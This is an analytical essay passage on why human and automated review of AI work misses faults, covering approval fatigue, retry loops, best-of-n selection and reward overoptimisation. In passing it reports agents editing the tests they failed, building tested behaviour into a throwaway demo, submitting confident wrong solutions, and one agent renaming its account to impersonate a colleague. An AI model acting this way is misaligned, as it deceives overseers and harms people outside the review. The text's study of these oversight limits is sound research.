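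Reviewers who intend to be careful may still review much as they did before. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code with an AI label but did not review it more thoroughly overall. Checking also takes effort. In another study that Wu and colleagues cite, programmers using the coding assistant Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions.

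Coding agents now run commands, install software and delete files as well as write code, and many ask permission first. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use them. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. The figures are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate how careless they are.

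Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports that they blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the result.

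With these figures, the formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the prompts achieve. Suppose that 1% of requested commands are dangerous, that users approve 97% of all commands, and that they approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. The share of approved commands that are dangerous is then 1% × 0.864 / 0.97, or 0.89%. Review has removed about a tenth of the danger, in relative terms, at the cost of a great many clicks. (The estimate combines ordinary users with testers, who may behave differently.)

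According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to reject a single command on those grounds.

Reviewers in a controlled study resisted more, but still approved many actions the user hadn't requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action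 approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions, or 40%. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate falls to 32%. But 12 people let the assistant read their private messages, even though the prompt plainly described the action. No real messages were involved, which may have made participants more permissive.

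In another of Yan's groups, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. They felt no less in control than the people who had decided on every action, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor measure of how much she misses.

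Research reviewers also miss errors, even ones that would be easy to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at the computer science conferences NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two references that were probably invented. Any reviewer could have found these by looking them up, so reviewers missed them by chance or for lack of time.

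### What retrying adds

A reject-and-retry loop gives the reviewer more to read. Another attempt takes almost no effort to generate, but her time is limited. If she accepts one attempt in ten and has half an hour of reviewing time for each one she accepts, she can spend about three minutes per attempt.

Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time needed to review one output properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some outputs or give each one less attention. Evidence from patent offices suggests that this lowers the quality of decisions. When a promotion cuts the hours examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are weaker on average.

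A team can miss more faults while its review appears to be going well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team reviews 100 outputs a week, 10% of them faulty, and catches nine of the ten faults. It then adopts a better model with half the fault rate and generates ten times as many outputs. With a tenth of the time to review each one, the team catches only 25 of the 50 faults each week and misses the other 25. The team sees only the faults it catches, which have risen from nine to 25.

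Attention also fades within a session. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If users still approved 97% of everything at that point, their review would remove only about 2% of the danger. The testers were judging separate commands, so their decline may not match that of an engineer who repeatedly rejects versions of the same page. Several crashes in a row might make her suspicious of the next version, or just impatient to finish.

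Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that approves every action automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

As models improve, reviewers also have fewer faults to find, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that they will miss a larger share of them. With Wolfe's original figures, though, missed faults still make up a smaller share of the better system's outputs. If 50% of outputs are faulty and reviewers miss 7% of the faults, 3.5% of all outputs are missed faults. If 1% are faulty and reviewers miss 30% of the faults, the share is 0.3%. Faults become 50 times rarer, and missed faults about 12 times rarer. The number of missed faults would rise only if people used the better system more than about 12 times as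 much, which is quite possible when a system becomes that much more useful.

Keeping reviewers alert may also become more expensive. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied how a company can motivate people to check an AI system's work. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they found that the pay needed to ensure consistent checking rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable. A company might then reasonably hold back from adopting better AI, skip human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

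Suppose, as a simplified example, that checking an output takes a reviewer effort she values at $1 and always reveals any fault. The company can't see whether she checks, only whether something goes wrong later, so it pays her a bonus for every output that causes no trouble. If she skips the check, she loses the bonus only when the output is faulty. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $10 if one output in ten is faulty, and at least $1,000 if one in a thousand is. In the second case, the company pays the bonus for nearly every output.

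The company could instead pay $1,000 for each genuine fault she finds, which would average only $1 per output. But she would then work through about a thousand outputs for each payment, with little to tell her in the meantime whether she was careful or unlucky. (Planting known faults is one way to shorten the wait.)

### Harms that the output does not show

More time and better pay help reviewers catch problems they would otherwise miss by chance. They help much less when the material under review lacks the information the reviewer needs. In 31 of the 290 reports about mishandled files, the prompt showed the user a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it is approving everything in that script, and a reviewer can't tell from the command whether the script deletes her photographs.

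Omissions are also hard to see, because there is no dangerous line to recognise. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, most participants found the SQL injection, which was visible in the code, but most missed the unchecked number, which was dangerous because a line was missing. The invoice page has the same kind of fault as the unchecked number. To find it, the engineer would have had to ask what else the page needed.

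Sometimes the damage appears only long after the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the median run the error entered 18% of the way through, and the median delay before it became visible was another 67% of the run. A reviewer approving each step as it came would often have approved the faulty one long before anything looked wrong. In 72% of the runs, the full log contained evidence against the error before the failure, although in most of those no agent acted on it. So a reviewer with time to read the whole log may notice a delayed fault that one approving individual steps might miss. Harms that arise only after the run ends appear in neither the steps nor the log.

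Other harms fall on people who take no part in the review, such as the customers whose invoices leak. Wang and colleagues discuss a failed run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

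Whether a reviewer can see a fault may also depend on her training. Some of the people who missed the SQL injection even after the warning did not know that such code was a vulnerability, so rest would not have helped them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Agents sometimes appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The laboratory's scientists could recognise this because they knew how the analysis should be done. Two managers who saw only the finished chart would probably both have accepted it.

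When an agent's actions take effect as it works, rejecting the attempt does not undo them. The failed run in the simulated company ended with no code downloaded and no server running, so any reviewer would have rejected it and asked the agent to try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name. The formula for the rate of harm among accepted attempts leaves out this damage, and each retry could cause more.

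## Why acceptance after many rejections is weaker evidence

When each attempt at a task is a fresh draw, a late acceptance is as trustworthy as an early one for that task. But across a company's tasks, work accepted on the tenth attempt would probably contain far more flaws than work accepted on the first, because the tasks that reach a tenth attempt are not typical of the tasks the company started with.

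### Easy tasks leave the loop early

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company gives a model 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. On an easy task, 60% of attempts are sound and pass review, 1% are flawed and pass, and the reviewer rejects the other 39%. On a hard task, 1% of attempts are sound and pass, 5% are flawed and pass, and the reviewer rejects the other 94%.

On every attempt, about 2% of accepted work on easy tasks is flawed (1 in 61), compared with about 83% on hard tasks (5 in 6). But the mix of remaining tasks changes quickly. After one attempt, 195 easy tasks and 470 hard ones remain. After nine, about 287 hard tasks remain and almost certainly no easy ones.

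| Attempt | Sound work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 305 | 30 | 9% |
| 2 | 122 | 25 | 17% |
| 3 | 50 | 23 | 31% |
| 4 | 22 | 21 | 49% |
| 5 | 11 | 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 3 | 14 | 83% |

Neither the model nor the reviewer has become worse by the tenth attempt. Each rejection is evidence about the task, though. Someone who starts out thinking that a task is as likely to be easy as hard should think it 71% likely to be hard after one rejection and 93% likely after three. Someone who already knows that the task is easy learns nothing from the rejections and can trust a late acceptance as much as an early one. (The same inference applies to a developer whose tenth trained model is the first to pass a safety test.)

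The earlier ceiling on hidden harm, the base rate divided by the acceptance rate, is also easy to misapply when tasks vary in difficulty, because it holds for each task separately. Across the 1,000 tasks, 3% of first attempts have a flaw that the reviewer would miss, and she accepts 33.5% of first attempts, which would give a ceiling of 9%. But if the company keeps retrying until every task passes, 42% of the accepted work is flawed.

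Late acceptances are less trustworthy only if the tasks where attempts rarely pass are also the ones where many of the passing attempts are flawed. If a reviewer keeps rejecting attempts because the model breaks some trivial formatting rule, a late acceptance is no cause for concern. Automatic reviewers can also reject work for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks. The programs rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. In the records that the researchers analysed more closely, about nine in ten of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. A long run of rejections from such a program is not evidence that the task is hard.

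### What a low pass rate implies

A team can sometimes tell from the pass rate that accepted work is suspect, before anyone inspects it. Suppose the tests for a task let through 5% of wrong attempts and all correct ones. If half of all attempts pass, about 5% of the passing attempts are wrong. If one in ten passes, 47% are wrong. A pass rate of one in twenty is what we would expect from a model that never gets the task right.

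In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to argue against searching for rare successes on hard maths problems, and then tested it. The model Qwen3-8B answered each problem up to eight times, and a program accepted any response whose final answer matched the reference answer. Three mathematicians with PhDs reviewed 300 accepted responses without knowing how many attempts the problems had needed. They judged 28% of the responses flawed when the first two attempts had produced one pass and one failure, 35% when the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth.

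With 100 responses in each group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is unlikely to be. The study left out problems where both of the first two attempts passed, so 28% is probably too high for first-attempt acceptances in general. Two AI judges found the same upward pattern but far fewer flaws. One judge's rate rose from 7% to 13% and the other's from 12% to 24%. A team relying on either judge would have seen the trend but badly underestimated how many responses were flawed.

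### Unit tests as the reviewer

Much of the interest in retrying comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

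But the same tests both selected the successful attempt and defined success, so the results could not reveal a false acceptance. Without a reliable checker, most of the gain from repeated attempts could not be achieved. On maths problems, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved in at least one attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from choosing an answer by majority vote or reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

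In *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the reviewer, then used much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to determine whether an accepted program was correct. They collected at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o.

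One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other faulty programs also passed, including some that crashed on an empty list and others that ran too slowly on large inputs.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. These wrong programs limit the share of tasks a model can solve correctly, however much computing power it spends on retries. If it retries until every task has an accepted program, the share it solves correctly is the average, across tasks, of the chance that an accepted program is correct. In the invented example that is 57.5%, the average of 98.4% for easy tasks and 16.7% for hard ones. A stronger model that gets 60% of the tasks right on its first attempt will therefore stay ahead,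 however often the weaker one retries. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, so better tests would have raised the limit.

False acceptances also became more common as the number of attempts grew. The researchers attributed this to the strongly bimodal distribution of difficulty, with many exercises that a model nearly always solved and many that it rarely solved. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gentle for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers found no explanation for the difference. By the reasoning above, a gentle increase requires either tasks of more similar difficulty or a weaker link between difficulty and false acceptance.

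In another experiment, they told the models to follow a naming convention, keep lines and functions short, or comment every line. For every model and every instruction, programs that passed only the original tests followed the instruction less often than correct programs did. Style therefore gives a person reading the code a clue to its correctness that the tests don't check. But these results, like the security figures for AI-written code, pool many exercises, so they don't show that the tidiest of several attempts at one exercise is the most likely to be correct.

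All these models are old, and the exercises are far simpler than the work people give to coding agents. The reviewer was also a fixed set of tests, whose standard, unlike a person's, stays the same from the first attempt to the hundredth.

### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated when to stop trying. They gave each correct acceptance a value of 1, gave each false acceptance a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and counted giving up as 0. Attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct acceptance, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

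Another round of attempts is worthwhile if the sound work it adds does more good than the flawed work does harm. If one flawed result does as much harm as one sound result does good, the company should stop after four rounds, because in the table above the fourth adds 22 sound results and 21 flawed ones, and the fifth adds 11 and 20. If a flawed result does twice as much harm as a sound one does good, the company should stop after three rounds. At four times as much it should stop after two, and at eight times after one. Above about ten times, even the first round does more harm than good.

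Sometimes it is best to set no limit on retries. The hard tasks yield five flawed acceptances for every sound one, so the company should keep retrying until a result is accepted if a flawed result does less than a fifth as much harm as a sound one does good. That might be reasonable for drafts of a birthday poem. For a page that handles customers' invoices, a flawed result probably does more than 8 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

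Knowing which tasks are hard would help more than any single limit on attempts. At a ratio of 4, the company should retry every easy task until it passes and never attempt a hard one. If nobody can sort the tasks in advance, limiting attempts is a crude way to get part of that benefit.

### Newer models and better verifiers

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out what retrying can achieve across seven benchmarks, using data that other researchers had released. For one task, let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. The probability that up to N attempts end with a correct answer is

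(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N)

The first factor is the share of acceptances that are correct, and it does not change with more attempts. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows.

Iyengar's figures also show that real tasks vary widely in difficulty. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

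Another of his results is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, though it may seem to contradict them. The original HumanEval tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. So a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, but its accepted work is more often right because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose every correct program passes. If a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, then out of every 100 programs, 14.5 are accepted on average and 4.5 of those are wrong, or 31%. If a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, 93 are accepted and 3 of those are wrong, or about 3%.

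AI judges can share blind spots, just as human reviewers with the same training do. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to maths problems fooled at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that rate by a quarter. Adding tests can fail to help for the same reason. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests based on a false premise about the task, and raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely improved the choice among 64 programs.

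### Coding agents and hidden tests

Coding agents usually write or run tests as they work and stop when the tests pass. Researchers can then run hidden tests to find what the agent's tests missed.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing early and late acceptance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fix and a test for each of 449 real software issues. On the first try, 229 fixes passed the model's test, and 50 of these (22%) failed the hidden tests. After up to 15 rounds of revision, 22 of the remaining 220 passed the model's test, and 14 of these (64%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the failure rates were 33% and 59%.

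Harder issues probably explain at least part of the jump. The model could also see the test it had failed, so it may have written fixes to suit that test, and in four of the 22 cases it changed the test itself. In a loop that draws fresh attempts, the model has no chance to do either.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. Of 54 fresh retries that fixed a bug, only three broke other tests in the project. When the agent could see a transcript of its failed attempt, 11 of 71 successful retries broke other tests. The low figure for fresh retries limits the worry, because it shows work that passes a good test after earlier failures can be mostly sound. Some of the breakages were trivial, such as a file that no longer met the project's formatting rules.

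*FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a project in stages. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the hidden tests passed 52.7% of the time, hardly more than the 50.4% for all stages. If the previous stage had failed the hidden tests, they passed 24.5% of the time. The earlier failure therefore predicted the result much better than the agent's own passing tests did. Difficulty is again only part of the reason, because the agent was building on already broken code.

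Agents also pass tests without doing what the user wanted. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), GPT-5.5 produced 227 fixes that passed the functional tests, but 67 (30%) broke the kind of constraints a code reviewer would enforce, even though the model had received them in advance. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to write a software library and had access to the tests. The agent put the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing.

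This problem tends to be worse in larger projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems to build, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features as a user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in project size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more rounds to improve their work did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the gap widened.

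Hidden tests are also an imperfect standard. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the first version of the new tests required particular details of the reference solution on 53 of the 500 issues, and the developers had to revise or remove those tests.

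*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined tests that seemed to require things the task description never mentioned. After the researchers loosened them, at least 64% of the previously failing fixes they regraded passed, compared with 32% on tasks where the tests had not looked suspicious. Such tests could exaggerate the difference between early and late acceptances, because a task with an unfair hidden test looks like one on which the model's accepted work is nearly always wrong.

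### Retrying or giving up

In the invented example, a limit of three attempts gives the company 477 sound results and 78 flawed ones, with 445 tasks unfinished. Raising the limit to ten adds 54 sound results and 122 flawed ones. Removing the limit adds 45 more sound results and about 225 more flawed ones. The company then has no unfinished tasks, and anyone who measures its progress by completed work will think the extra attempts were worthwhile.

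The effect is clearest on tasks the system cannot do at all. If the reviewer misses 5% of flawed attempts, a loop with no limit on attempts always ends with the reviewer accepting a flawed one, after 20 attempts on average. If the reviewer misses 0.5%, the loop still ends this way, but after 200 attempts on average. With a limit of ten attempts, lowering the miss rate from 5% to 0.5% cuts the chance of a flawed acceptance from 40% to 5%.

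Whether more attempts look worthwhile therefore depends on how one scores giving up. Iyengar scores it the same as a wrong answer, and by that measure another attempt can never hurt. This suits an exam with no penalty for guessing. Stroebl and colleagues score giving up as better than a wrong answer, and so find that retrying soon becomes harmful. Their scoring seems right whenever an unfinished task goes to someone who can do it or at least knows it is unfinished.

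Agents left to decide for themselves often submit work on tasks they cannot do. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports that on 19 of 50 software tasks, GPT-5 submitted a solution in all five runs and never solved the task. A Gemini model did the same on 4 of 50. Someone who checked only whether the agent had finished would have missed these failures.

Letting an agent continue after its tests pass also doesn't help much. In one set of experiments in *Done, But Still Working* (2026), 25–34% of the runs that passed a test of the agent's choosing did so with a faulty fix, but only 2–6% later reached a correct one. Stopping at the first pass saves computing time and loses few correct fixes, but it leaves the faulty ones among the accepted fixes.

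## Choosing the best-looking of many attempts

An engineer who keeps the first invoice page that passes her tests applies the same standard however many pages she rejects. If she instead asks for a batch of pages and keeps the one an AI judge scores highest, a larger batch raises her standard, even if she doesn't intend to raise it. On average, the best of n attempts scores higher than a fraction n/(n + 1) of everything the model might have written, which puts the best of 16 at about the 94th percentile and the best of 1,000 at the 99.9th.

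A judge's score partly reflects things unrelated to quality, and an attempt at the 99.9th percentile may owe more of its position to them than an attempt at the 94th does. A higher bar is therefore not certain to help, as it would be if the judge measured only true quality.

When every attempt is bad, a loop that waits for an adequate page can reach its limit and return nothing, while best-of-n still returns one of them.

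### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers usually measure how hard a procedure selects by KL divergence. If Q is the original distribution of outputs and P is the changed one, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. It is zero if nothing has changed. An output that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or 2.3, weighted by how often it now occurs. (All logarithms here are natural.)

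For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of possible outputs that a given output beats. A single attempt is equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1, while the best of n attempts is n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a single attempt to land near a given u. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over where the winner lands gives

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

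Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, and one scores higher. Selection can at most return the higher-scoring answer every time, which doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 1.8 for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when each possible output is so improbable that n attempts rarely include a duplicate, which is usually true of a page of code but not of a yes-or-no answer.

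Because KL divergence is an average, a low value does not rule out a large increase in a rare harm. If a harmful output goes from occurring once in a million attempts to once in a thousand, that adds only about 0.006 to the divergence. Best-of-16 could not cause this thousandfold increase, because it makes no output more than 16 times as likely, but a training method limited only by KL divergence could.

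### The rise and fall of true quality

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then drew many outputs from a language model of the GPT-3 family, kept the one that a proxy scored highest, and checked its gold score.

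As n grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a single attempt followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further selection reduces it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 16, for example, the gain would be gone at about n = 4,200, and beyond that the engineer would do better to take one attempt at random.

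Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to known results would be, though they had no theory from which to derive it.

Larger proxies, and those trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores and a smaller drop after the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When the model writing the outputs had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, selection improved its gold score less because it started out better, but the score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

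### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the gain. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of K and log M is the bottleneck. Selection leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused when K is below log M, and goes further than that information can support when K is above it. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of attempts worth ranking grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

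The limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and nothing is known about the others. No one can do better than picking the best of those 2M, and the best of many normally distributed values grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The proof assumes that each output's true quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and that whoever picks the pairs to compare does not know in advance which outputs are good.

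To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they ranked up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. The law accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks, though for the smallest proxy, plain log M did almost exactly as well. Adding data helps little, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

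The law describes the best achievable gain, so it levels off where Gao and colleagues' curve turns down. The experiments tested how the height of the peak depends on the data, but did not test the decline after it.

Aouad and colleagues also added noise to the comparisons, so that about a third disagreed with the gold model's scores. The law still held, with a slightly looser fit of around 95%. Random mistakes like these tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, unlike blind spots that all the raters share.

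### How errors win the top score

Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts doesn't always lower quality, even though scores are imperfect. Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. When an attempt scores above average, half of its lead comes from quality and half from luck, on average. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best-scoring of 16 attempts has an expected score about 2.5 above average and a true quality about 1.25 above. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3.

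So the engineer keeps getting better pages by sampling more of them, though the score exaggerates how good they are. In general, the share of a page's lead in score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind cannot explain their results, because quality never declines under this model.

The result is different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the errors are usually small, but one attempt in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the judge give it a very high score, whatever the quality of the rest. Among 16 attempts, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1.6%, so ranking works nearly as well as before. Among 10,000 attempts, at least one almost certainly contains it, and such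 an attempt wins. The engineer then gets a page that is, on average, no better than one picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They considered a procedure that accepts any attempt scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted attempts falls back to that of an unselected attempt as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. The loss comes from raising the threshold towards infinity, so someone who accepts the first attempt above a moderate, fixed threshold may never encounter it.

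Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues used two open ones to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores like these suggest light-tailed errors, though the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. A score with a fixed maximum, such as the share of tests passed, cannot have a heavy tail.

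If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad attempts but noisy for mediocre ones. The noise is light-tailed, yet the highest scores still go mostly to mediocre attempts, because an unusually lucky mediocre attempt is more common than an outstanding one. Gao and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which longer answers tend to be better in ordinary outputs, so a reward model learns to score them higher. Selection then favors answers that are far longer than any in the training data, even though the extra length no longer helps.

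### When wrong answers vary more than right ones

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) predicts when more attempts will reduce accuracy on problems with definite answers. It compares the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μc and spread σc, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μw and spread σw. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus the spread times √(2 log n). The means therefore decide which group has the top score when there are few attempts, but the spreads decide it when there are many, so accuracy eventually falls if σw is larger than σc.

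If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first improves and then declines. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the spreads differ by 0.25 instead, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000, and if they differ by 0.1, n* is more attempts than anyone could draw. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether a loop goes wrong almost at once or works well in practice.

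The formula gives a rough crossover point rather than the exact best n. It ignores how common right answers are, and Yano and colleagues do not rely on the approximation below 32 attempts, so the figure of 7 indicates only that the crossover comes after a small number of attempts.

They also scored 10,000 existing responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. One plausible reason is that there are many ways to be wrong, some obvious and some persuasive.

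Testing a judge on pairs can therefore be badly misleading. Going from one attempt to two improves accuracy if the judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one more than half the time. A judge can comfortably exceed that rate and still choose a wrong answer nearly every time from a large enough pool.

The same contest can determine how often hidden harms get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of invoice pages carry a hidden harm. Scores for harmless pages have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Scores for harmful pages have the same mean but a spread of 1.5, perhaps because the shortcuts that cause the harm ruin some pages and make others look unusually clean. The table shows what happens if the engineer accepts the first page that scores above a given threshold.

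| Lowest score accepted | Average number of attempts | Accepted pages with a hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 | 6 | 3% |
| 2 | 41 | 8% |
| 3 | 560 | 26% |
| 4 | 9,300 | 71% |

Accepting any above-average page does not increase an engineer's chance of getting a harmful one. But an engineer who holds out for a page that only one attempt in 9,300 can match will usually get a harmful page, even though the judge does not favour harmful pages on average.

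If the harmful pages had a spread of 0.5 instead, the result would reverse, and almost none of them would pass a bar of 2 or more. Someone who knows only that harmful and harmless pages score the same on average cannot tell which result to expect.

### What the score leaves out

Even a score that accurately measures what it covers can leave out something that matters. As argued earlier, selection changes an unscored harm only if that harm is connected with the score. They may be connected if the scored and unscored qualities compete for the same resources.

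*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. In the model, the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the score includes only revenue and engagement.

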